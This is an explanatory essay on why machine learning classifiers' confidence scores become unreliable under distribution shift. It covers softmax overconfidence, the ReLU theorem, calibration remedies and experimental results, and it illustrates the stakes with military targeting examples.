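# Why machine learning systems cannot reliably certify their own competence under distribution shift

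## What it means for a system to certify its own competence

Many machine learning systems return each answer with a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Engineers use this number to decide when the system should act on its answer. When the number is low, a medical program can pass the scan to a doctor, and a weapon could in principle not fire. Such designs assume that the estimate stays accurate when the inputs differ from those the developers used to build and test the system.

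In a US Air Force test, an experimental target-recognition program greatly overestimated its own accuracy when its input data changed. It had learned to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the missile obliquely. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly straight above. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, who described the test in 2021. Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", but he was more worried that "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." He blamed the training data and not the algorithm. The training data explains the low accuracy, since it gave the program little information about the view from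 above, but it doesn't explain why the program's confidence fell far too little, if at all, when the view changed.

Almost nothing else about the test is public, so it is useful as an illustration but hardly as a measurement. The Air Force has published no report, so the number of images, the design of the program and the rule for counting an output as right are unknown. Simpson may have meant that the program's confidence averaged 90 per cent, or that it was highly confident in nine cases out of ten. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so an outsider can't tell which change lowered the program's accuracy. Retellings add to the confusion. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* refers to a surface-to-air missile and a "90% confidence interval", which is a different statistical concept, and Air Force Times says the 25 per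 cent figure was "in real conditions".

A fall of that size is still plausible. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained neural networks to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images and varied the angle from which the radar looked down. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate at that angle. Average accuracy was 58 per cent when the training and test angles differed by 15 degrees, 39 per cent when they differed by 30, and 26 per cent when they differed by 45. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent. Published results for military vehicles show a smaller drop. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) gives an average of 98 per cent at a viewing angle of 30 degrees and 76 per cent at 45.

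### Classifiers and their confidence

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, say "launcher", "lorry" and "bus". Developers fit it to training data, which consists of inputs paired with labels that give the correct class. They then measure its accuracy, the share of inputs on which its answer matches the label, on test data. These are labelled inputs that they kept out of training and normally took from the same source. In use, inputs come without labels, so nobody can simply count the mistakes of, for example, a target recogniser in the field.

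For each input, a neural network classifier computes one raw score per class, z₁ to zₙ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) treats the class with the largest probability as the network's answer and that probability as its confidence. If a network scores launcher, lorry and bus at 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 58.3, so the network answers "launcher" with confidence 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94.

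The probabilities always sum to 1 over the listed classes and depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −96, −99 and −100 also give the first class a probability of 0.94. An input that fits none of the classes therefore still gets an answer, with high confidence whenever one class scores much higher than the rest. The formula does not measure how close the input is to the training data.

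### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. Even large general-purpose models can make unacceptable errors under shift, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of such models. The types of shift are easiest to tell apart using x for the input and y for the label.

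In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes, while the relation between input and correct label, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. Weather also changes the inputs on the battlefield. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 news report cited by Air Force Times. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Shift may not explain the whole drop, because fog would hide objects from even a perfect observer.

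In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained in August to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, when 0.1 per cent of patients have it, and still in use during a January outbreak. Suppose the true rate is then 5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia for any given X-ray are about 53 times higher, so an image whose correct probability of pneumonia was 10 per cent in August has a correct probability of 85 per cent in January, but the unchanged model still assigns it 10 per cent.

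Patriot, the American air-defence system, had largely automatic procedures suited to heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq in 2003 it had nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft. Patriot is not a learned classifier, but the arithmetic of such a lopsided mix applies to any recogniser. Suppose one catches 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes 1 per cent of aircraft for missiles. If it meets equal numbers of each, 99 per cent of its alarms are right. In the Iraqi mix, counting each sortie as one aircraft to classify, it would raise about 410 false alarms and 9 true ones. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the US Army has since stopped using Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, though the system still has it.

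Unseen classes are kinds of object that appear in use but are not on the classifier's list. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. A military example is an enemy vehicle that enters service after training ends. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) describes existing neural-network recognisers as relying on a closed-world assumption that only classes from the training data will appear. Some newer systems can label an object "unknown", but according to *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which has authors at the US Army Research Laboratory, even the best of them fail on objects very unlike the training classes.

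Shaya tested a case much like this one. Ten of the 40 vehicle types had training images at one angle but none at the test angle, while the other 30 had images at both. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks correctly classified 9 per cent of the ten types' images, down from 22 per cent when no type had training images at the test angle. They assigned 89.5 per cent of the ten types' images to one of the other 30 types, compared with the 75 per cent expected from uniform guessing. Shaya calls these errors "confident misidentifications", which goes slightly beyond the data because the paper reports the assigned labels but no confidence values.

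Real shifts tend to combine several kinds of change. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight types of object detector, all trained on civilian data, on new footage from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The footage included snow, rain, tree cover and battle tanks. The best detector reached nearly 30 per cent average precision, a score that combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The correct label for an unchanged picture can also change, as when an army captures enemy vehicles and drives them itself.

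### Reporting, being right on average, and certifying

People who say that a system "knows how sure it is" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A classifier needs only a softmax to report a confidence, and it reports one for every input, including pure noise. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung et al., 2024) separates a system's prediction from its self-assessment, the accompanying measure of confidence. That distinction is useful to a designer, but a softmax classifier derives both from the same scores. The confidence is therefore not an independent check on the prediction, since whatever distorts the prediction can also distort the confidence.

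Being right on average is a claim about many cases from a particular source. Accuracy is one such claim and calibration is another. Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, its answers with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

A calibrated model that gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should get 80 of them right. Researchers often summarise the departure from this ideal in a single figure, the expected calibration error. The probability on the left is taken over one joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the repair methods that Guo and colleagues compare all assume that training, validation and test data share that distribution. A model can therefore be calibrated for one source of data and not for another.

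Shaya's work on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, shows how much a good average can conceal. A network scored 99 per cent on the standard test. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, retrained the network on the thin frame of background that remained, and still got 73 per cent. On the newer set of 40 civilian vehicles, a network that scored 97 per cent on held-out images from its training scenes scored 23 per cent in new scenes. The high scores were genuine, but they measured performance only on those collections.

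Certifying is the strongest claim because it guarantees correctness, or an error rate, in the conditions the system actually meets. This is roughly what the US defence research agency DARPA wanted when it launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) describes a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that in such conditions it tells people from objects with 90 per cent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 per cent, from fewer than 100 attempts. Unlike a softmax output, each figure comes with the conditions it applies to and a count of past attempts, so the passenger can see that the 99 per cent rests on about one error. The passenger still has to assume that tonight's rain is like the rain in which those attempts were made.

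Safety engineers specify an operational design domain, the range of conditions their safety claims cover. Hodge and colleagues state that no guarantee of safety can be assumed outside this domain, and that in a complex environment it is hard to tell when a system has left it.

A system without such a guarantee may still be right. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes a combatant who believes a person is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. The belief is true, but only by luck, because the organisation also helps wounded fighters. A classifier that correctly identifies a missile from an unfamiliar angle may also be right only by luck, even if it reports a confidence of 0.94.

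### The firing threshold

A decision-maker can turn a confidence score into an action by comparing it with a threshold. Canal and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player may open a closed box or walk away. Walking away is worth $20, while opening is worth $80 if the box holds a prize and nothing if it is empty. An AI system reports a confidence c that the prize is there. Opening is worth more on average if 80 × c is greater than 20, so the player should open whenever c is above 25 per cent. This rule works as long as c matches how often the boxes are full. Suppose the game moves to another room, where boxes with a reported 30 per cent are full only 10 per cent of the time. The player opens them expecting an average of $24 but gets $8, which is less than the $20 for walking away.

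A firing threshold applies the same rule to a weapon, which may fire only when its confidence reaches a set value. If a designer sets the threshold at 0.9, anyone who trusts the weapon's confidence will expect at most 10 of every 100 targets it approves to be wrong. If the program in Simpson's test had controlled the weapon, with 90 per cent confidence and 25 per cent accuracy, about 75 of the 100 would have been wrong.

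That calculation assumes that each approved target had a confidence of about 90 per cent, and that the approved targets were right no more often than the rest. The second assumption may be too harsh, since correct answers often carry somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones. But even if the program approved every correct answer, most of its approvals were wrong. If Simpson meant that the program was above the threshold in 90 cases out of 100, at least 65 of those 90 approvals were wrong, because only 25 of the 100 answers were right. If he meant an average confidence of 0.9, more than half of the outputs must have had a confidence of 0.8 or higher. A threshold of 0.8 would then have approved more than 50 targets, at most 25 of them correctly, whereas the designer expected no more than one in five to be wrong.

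The designer could have learned this from labels for the overhead images, but a weapon in the field has no labels. It has only what it kept from training, its current inputs, and its own outputs. Can a system establish from these alone that its answers are reliable in conditions unlike those of its tests? If it can do so only under assumptions about how the conditions have changed, can anyone check those assumptions before the weapon fires?

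## Why classifiers make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

Softmax has no "none of these" option, so a network trained to tell cats from dogs still labels a picture of a pizza as one or the other, as Miani notes in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). If the pizza produces a score of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, the network answers "cat" with confidence 0.98.

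The 0.98 is best read as the probability that the picture shows a cat, given that it shows either a cat or a dog. Even a perfect statistical model of cats and dogs could produce it. Suppose pictures like this one have a probability density of 10⁻⁴⁰ among cat pictures and 10⁻⁴² among dog pictures. If cats and dogs are equally common, Bayes' rule makes "cat" 99 per cent likely, because the result depends only on the ratio of the two densities, however small they are. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the same problem geometrically. Softmax confidence depends on where an input lies relative to the boundaries between classes, so an input far from every class can get high confidence, while a member of a class that lies close to a boundary gets low confidence.

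Training makes high confidence the normal output. The usual training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This penalty keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so training keeps widening the lead even after the network gets the answer right. The penalty applies only to training inputs and puts no direct limit on the scores for an unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of a pizza. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers against copying, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The other nine classes together typically got less than a millionth of the probability, which corresponds to a lead of about 14 in the raw scores. If an unfamiliar photograph produced a lead only one-fifth as large, the network's confidence would still be above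 0.9.

### The ReLU theorem

For many neural networks, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These include many of the convolutional networks used for images.

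The proof begins with the shape of the function that such a network computes. For any input, each ReLU unit is either on, and passes its value on unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. While this on-off pattern stays the same, the network is a chain of linear steps, so every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The pattern changes only at flat boundaries, which divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

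Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The ray cannot leave a convex region and return to it later, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance it stays in one region for good. In that region the score of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. Let m be the class with the largest value of vₖ · x. Its lead over any other class j is

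α(vₘ − vⱼ) · x + (aₘ − aⱼ)

which grows in proportion to α. The confidence in class m is 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−lead over j)], with the sum running over the other classes. As the leads grow, every term of the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, because such classes could have tied scores at any distance along the ray. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak. It usually is for a trained network, but it fails in any region where a whole layer of units is off and the output is constant. "Almost any direction" excludes the directions in which two classes tie exactly, which together have zero volume. The theorem does not give the distance at which confidence becomes high.

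A network with one input number, x, and two classes, A and B, can show the effect. Suppose its scores are x for A and −x for B, so that A leads by 2x and the network's confidence in A is 1 / [1 + exp(−2x)]. Suppose also that all the training examples lie between −2 and 2. At x = 1 the confidence is 0.88, which may be about right if 88 per cent of the training examples near that point belong to A. At x = 5 it is 0.99995, though the nearest training example is at least 3 units away. The higher figure comes from extending the straight-line scores beyond the training data, and nothing in the data supports it.

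Adjusting the confidence afterwards does not remove the effect. If both scores are divided by 2, the confidence still reaches 0.99995, but at x = 10 instead of x = 5. Hein and colleagues also tried the construction on real networks, brightening images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. In the same paper, they proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks. The scores of these networks fade with distance from the training examples, so the probabilities approach an even split as that distance grows.

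### How far the theorem reaches

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a noise image brightened 28-fold is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. Some radar systems fit its assumptions even less well. Shaya stretched the contrast of every radar image between its own 1st and 99th percentiles, so making an image ten times brighter would not change the network's input.

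Similar errors also occur within the valid range. When Hein and colleagues forced their brightened noise back into that range, ordinary networks classified at least 98.7 per cent of the images with more than 95 per cent confidence.

The theorem's conclusion is also weaker for many current networks, including most large language models, because they contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that this keeps the class scores bounded, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation, an older technique that takes its scale from the training data, does not bound the scores.

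Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result for networks that predict a number instead of a class. They show that if an infinitely wide network has at least one layer normalisation, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays bounded even far from the training data. This holds only for the weights that training produces, since other weights that fit the data equally well can give outputs of any size. In their experiments, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the output of networks with a single layer normalisation soon levelled off.

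A bounded score can still be large. If A's lead in the two-class example levelled off at 10, confidence in A would level off at 0.99995. The theorem's limit does not describe many of the networks now in use, but these networks can still be highly confident about inputs unlike their training data.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that the picture of an input moving along a ray to infinity is misleading for images. They trained each network on one of five image collections and tested it on the other four. When one familiar and one unfamiliar image were picked at random, the familiar one received higher confidence about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They attribute this to the later layers responding to features that distinguish the training classes. Unrelated images contain few of these features, or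 odd combinations of them, so the leading class tends to have a smaller lead.

Their score fell 11.6 points short of perfect. They attribute 4.2 points to the kind of extrapolation in the theorem and to ordinary ambiguity between training classes. They attribute the other 7.4 to overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce the same numbers in the network's final layer. The split depends on how well they modelled those numbers, but it suggests that extrapolation was the smaller problem. With networks pretrained on a large photograph collection, the success rate rose to about 99 per cent.

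These results are encouraging, but the task was fairly easy because the unfamiliar images came from unrelated collections. The results also concern only how the confidences rank, and a network can rank familiar images above unfamiliar ones while assigning far too much confidence to both. One of Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on images of house numbers, although none of its ten classes was a number.

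### Errors close to the training data

Two kinds of confident error call for different remedies. A far error happens on an input far from all the training data, where the data did not constrain the network's scores. A near error happens on an input that has the features the network uses to recognise a training class but does not belong to that class. For example, if every missile launcher in the training images stood in a forest clearing, the network might mistake a civilian lorry parked in a similar clearing for a launcher. The Air Force test probably produced near errors, since an overhead view of a missile is still a normal sensor image.

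Ming, Yin and Li (2021) deliberately produced near errors in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. They then tested the networks on scenes with no birds. On average, the networks labelled 93.9 per cent of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7 per cent of the land scenes "landbird".

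Those figures describe labels, but confidence was high as well. With 70 per cent of the training birds in their usual habitat, a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95 per cent of normal bird pictures also accepted 75 per cent of the birdless scenes and 48 per cent of pictures from unrelated collections. Ming and colleagues also prove that inputs with the misleading feature and none of the relevant ones can get arbitrarily high confidence.

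A classifier that relies on a shortcut can also be less confident than it should be. Zohrabi and colleagues show this with artificial data and illustrate it with an example in which dogs usually appear on grass and wolves on snow. A classifier that relies on the background may give the label "dog" higher confidence for a cat on grass than for a dog on snow.

Radar networks rely on backgrounds too. In Shaya's experiments, a network given only the background identified 76 per cent of vehicles in the training scenes but 7 per cent in new scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes from 23 to 31 per cent. Shaya then found that SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on backgrounds more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79 per cent on the MSTAR military set and the other network scored 73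 per cent, although the two scored equally on complete images. This is a single pretrained model, but the result is some evidence that more pretraining data of the right type will not remove the problem. Miani similarly judges that larger models and datasets reduce miscalibration without eliminating it.

Models that state their confidence in words can also be insensitive to evidence that should change it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by replacing the visual part of a model's working with something substantially different. The stated confidence barely changed in about 40 per cent of cases, and in 82 to 90 per cent after training meant to improve calibration. The ReLU theorem does not apply to stated confidence, which is not a softmax probability.

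### What the remedies fix

The most direct remedy is to train for low confidence. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised any confidence above an even split, including on the image near each noise image that a search found to produce the highest confidence. For their CIFAR-10 network, this cut average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the minimum with ten classes, and on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. Accuracy on the original task did not fall. However, average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs showing other kinds of object. The method also does not guarantee low confidence far from the training data. The network is still a ReLU network, and brightening the noise 45-fold, instead of 8-fold, again brought its confidence to 99.9 per cent.

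Another option is to add a "none of these" class and train it on miscellaneous images. An ordinary extra class has a score that grows linearly like the others, so the theorem still applies and any class may score highest. Rashid and colleagues tested a digit-recognition network with such a class on noise. It rejected every image they had brightened 10,000-fold, but accepted 99.9 per cent of those they had moved a long way in a random direction.

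Their own version computes the extra class's score from the squares of the final-layer numbers, with positive weights. Far from the training data, the squares outgrow any linear score. They prove that confidence in the original classes then cannot tend to 1 and that, for ReLU networks, the extra class scores highest in almost every direction. In their tests, this version rejected all the far-away noise. On more realistic images, with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs, the network trained on CIFAR-100 still accepted 26 per cent of unfamiliar ones, averaged over six test sets, compared with 77 per cent for a standard network.

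A Bayesian treatment replaces the single set of final-layer weights with a probability distribution over weights and averages the resulting predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse the two-class case. If μ is the average weight and s² its variance, the lead μx in a one-input example becomes approximately

μx / √(1 + πs²x²/8)

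The top and bottom of this fraction both grow in proportion to x, so the lead levels off and confidence stays below a fixed cap. How low the cap is depends on the variance. Applied to the earlier example, the two remedies with proofs give these confidences in class A:

| Classifier | x = 1 | x = 5 | Very large x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.88 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Added class with score x²/2 − 4 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0 |
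| Bayesian, variance 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Bayesian, variance 10 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

With a variance of 1, confidence is capped at 0.96, which would still pass a firing threshold of 0.9. A variance of 10 lowers the cap to 0.73 but also lowers confidence at x = 1, where the original figure may have been right. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, makes the variance grow faster with distance, so that the probabilities approach an even split far from the data while predictions near the data stay much the same.

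Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, make a classifier give all classes nearly equal probabilities on unfamiliar inputs by also modelling the inputs themselves. They estimate how probable an input is among familiar images and among images in general, and use the ratio to weight the network's prediction against equal probabilities for every class. Their theorem gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class can have a probability much above 1/M, where M is the number of classes. They can also guarantee low confidence throughout a neighbourhood of a chosen noise image.

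All these proofs concern inputs that are far from the data or in regions the method already treats as unfamiliar, and the lorry in the clearing is neither. If it produces the same final-layer numbers as a launcher, every confidence computed from those numbers is the same for both, whether the last layer is Bayesian or has an extra class. Meinke and Hein's method uses the input itself, but its guarantee holds only beyond a certain distance from the data, and the lorry's image may be much closer than that. Neither their method nor the two-class form of the Bayesian method changes which of the original classes ranks highest, so neither corrects a wrong answer.

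Low confidence can be inaccurate too. Suppose a ten-class recogniser is right about 60 per cent of vehicles at night, and one of these methods lowers its confidence to 0.1, an even split across the ten classes, because night images are unlike its training data. Its confidence would then be far too low, and a weapon using it would hold fire for a reason unrelated to the recogniser's real error rate. Setting the confidence to 0.6 would require knowing how often the recogniser is right at night, and a guarantee of an even split far from the training data does not provide that information.

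## How calibration breaks down when the data change

Real models miss perfect calibration by different amounts at different levels of confidence. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

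ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. For 1,000 labelled answers from an imaginary classifier, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
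| 0.8 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.028 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.036, which some papers write as 3.6 per cent. If the images become blurred and accuracy in the top bin falls to 0.60 while everything else stays the same, that bin contributes 0.7 × 0.34, or 0.238, and the ECE rises to 0.246.

The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, although overconfidence is far more dangerous when a system has a firing threshold. Studies also choose their bins differently, so small differences between their ECE figures mean little.

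### Temperature scaling

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The largest score stays the largest, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change. Developers choose T using labelled examples kept out of training, usually by minimising the average of the training penalty, −log p, on those examples.

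Suppose a two-class network gives one class a logit 4 higher than the other. Its confidence is 1 / [1 + exp(−4)], or 0.98. If answers with this lead are right only 88 per cent of the time on the held-out examples, a temperature of 2 corrects the problem by halving the lead, which lowers the confidence to 0.88. If the network is then used on harder images, where answers with a lead of 4 are right 62 per cent of the time, the correct temperature for these answers is about 8.2. Nobody can work that out without labels for the new images, so the confidence stays at 0.88.

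A correction is needed partly because of how models are trained. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the ECE of image networks and a language model during training or fine-tuning. ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. One network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data was best calibrated after 60. Continued training increases the top class's lead in score over the other classes. A temperature above 1 removes some of that increase, but the right amount to remove depends on how hard the images are.

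### The 2019 experiments

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the best-known test of calibration under shift, compares ordinary softmax confidence with temperature scaling and several methods that average many predictions. The ensemble method averages the probabilities from ten separately trained networks. Dropout runs one network many times, switching off a different random selection of its units each time. Variational inference, a Bayesian method, learns a probability distribution for each weight and averages predictions over those distributions. The paper also tests versions of dropout and variational inference that vary only the final layer and so need less computation.

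For the main experiments, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. Every image kept its correct label. They fitted the temperature on unaltered images, as a developer would have to.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruption increased. The paper's appendix gives the quartiles of expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered test sets.

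| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Final-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

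Temperature scaling did better than no correction at every point in this table, but its error on CIFAR-10 was eight times as large at the upper quartile as at the lower one. On a third task, predicting clicks on online advertisements, it made calibration worse. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced some input values with random ones, the median ECE was 0.097 without the correction and 0.113 with it.

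Ensembles held up best under large shifts. On CIFAR-10, their lower quartile was slightly worse than with dropout or temperature scaling, but their upper quartile was much better. The extra size of ten networks doesn't seem to be the reason, because doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or large shifts. Five networks gave most of the benefit.

A more likely reason is that networks with different random starting weights tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three of five networks give "launcher" a probability of 0.95 and the other two give it 0.05, the ensemble's average is 0.59. Averaging lowers confidence only when the networks disagree. If all five had learned to recognise launchers by the forest clearing around them, they would all give "launcher" a high probability for a lorry in a clearing, and the average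 would be high too.

Good calibration on the ordinary test set was a poor guide to calibration under shift. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on normal images, but it gave the best probabilities once the digits were rotated or moved far enough. It was hard to get working on larger problems such as ImageNet.

The researchers also gave the networks inputs that belonged to none of their classes. With most of the methods, networks trained on digits gave highly confident answers for images from an unrelated collection. In another test, networks trained on ten classes of bacteria received DNA sequences from those ten mixed with sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 per cent of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right, whereas a user who set a threshold of 0.9 would expect at least 90 per cent. This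 accuracy depends on how many of the sequences in the mix come from unknown bacteria.

### Newer vision models

Some newer image models are underconfident on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three recent models with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the recent models, was 86.2 per cent accurate. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 per cent, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

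Under shift, the recent models became better calibrated than the older ones. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the recent models fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older models rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. Hekler and colleagues attribute this to two errors cancelling. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every model they tested, and if a model starts out underconfident, this reduces its calibration error until it becomes overconfident.

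A shift in the data can make an underconfident model look better calibrated even though its confidence falls by much less than its accuracy. Suppose a model is right 86 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 77 per cent. If a shift lowers its accuracy by 16 points, to 70 per cent, and its confidence by only 9 points, to 68 per cent, the gap between them shrinks from 9 points to 2. If its developers had first used temperature scaling to raise the average confidence to 86 per cent, the same 9-point drop would have left it at 77 per cent, 7 points above the model's accuracy.

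In the experiments, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but raised it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool an older network. For another recent model, EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.034 at the heaviest level of artificial corruption. A developer who knows that the data will shift might therefore prefer to leave some underconfidence, but how much depends on the size of the shift, which is usually unknown.

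The advantage also disappeared when the models were retrained to classify skin lesions. ECE again rose with the error rate in all of them. The researchers conclude that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs rather than from the networks' design.

A larger study is more encouraging. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on real shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains and photographs from new places. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, were clearly better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. A separate check on model size suggested that the pretraining caused the improvement. Ensembles of three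 models improved calibration further, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that single models were better calibrated under shift if unrelated pictures of textures, about one for every ten normal images, were added when fitting the temperature. This simple change helped in every task, even for medical images, and worked at least as well as a recent method designed for shift. However, it often worsened calibration on familiar data, probably because the texture pictures raise the temperature and so lower confidence on all data, shifted or not. In ensembles, adding the pictures often harmed calibration.

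Results for satellite and aerial images, which are closer to military use, are much worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, with a simple classifier on top of each. On clear images the average accuracy was 0.84 and the ECE was below 0.04. At the third of five grades of simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 0.34, and the average ECE rose to 0.40 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Cloud hides the ground, so no classifier could have kept its accuracy, but a calibrated one would have lowered its confidence to match.

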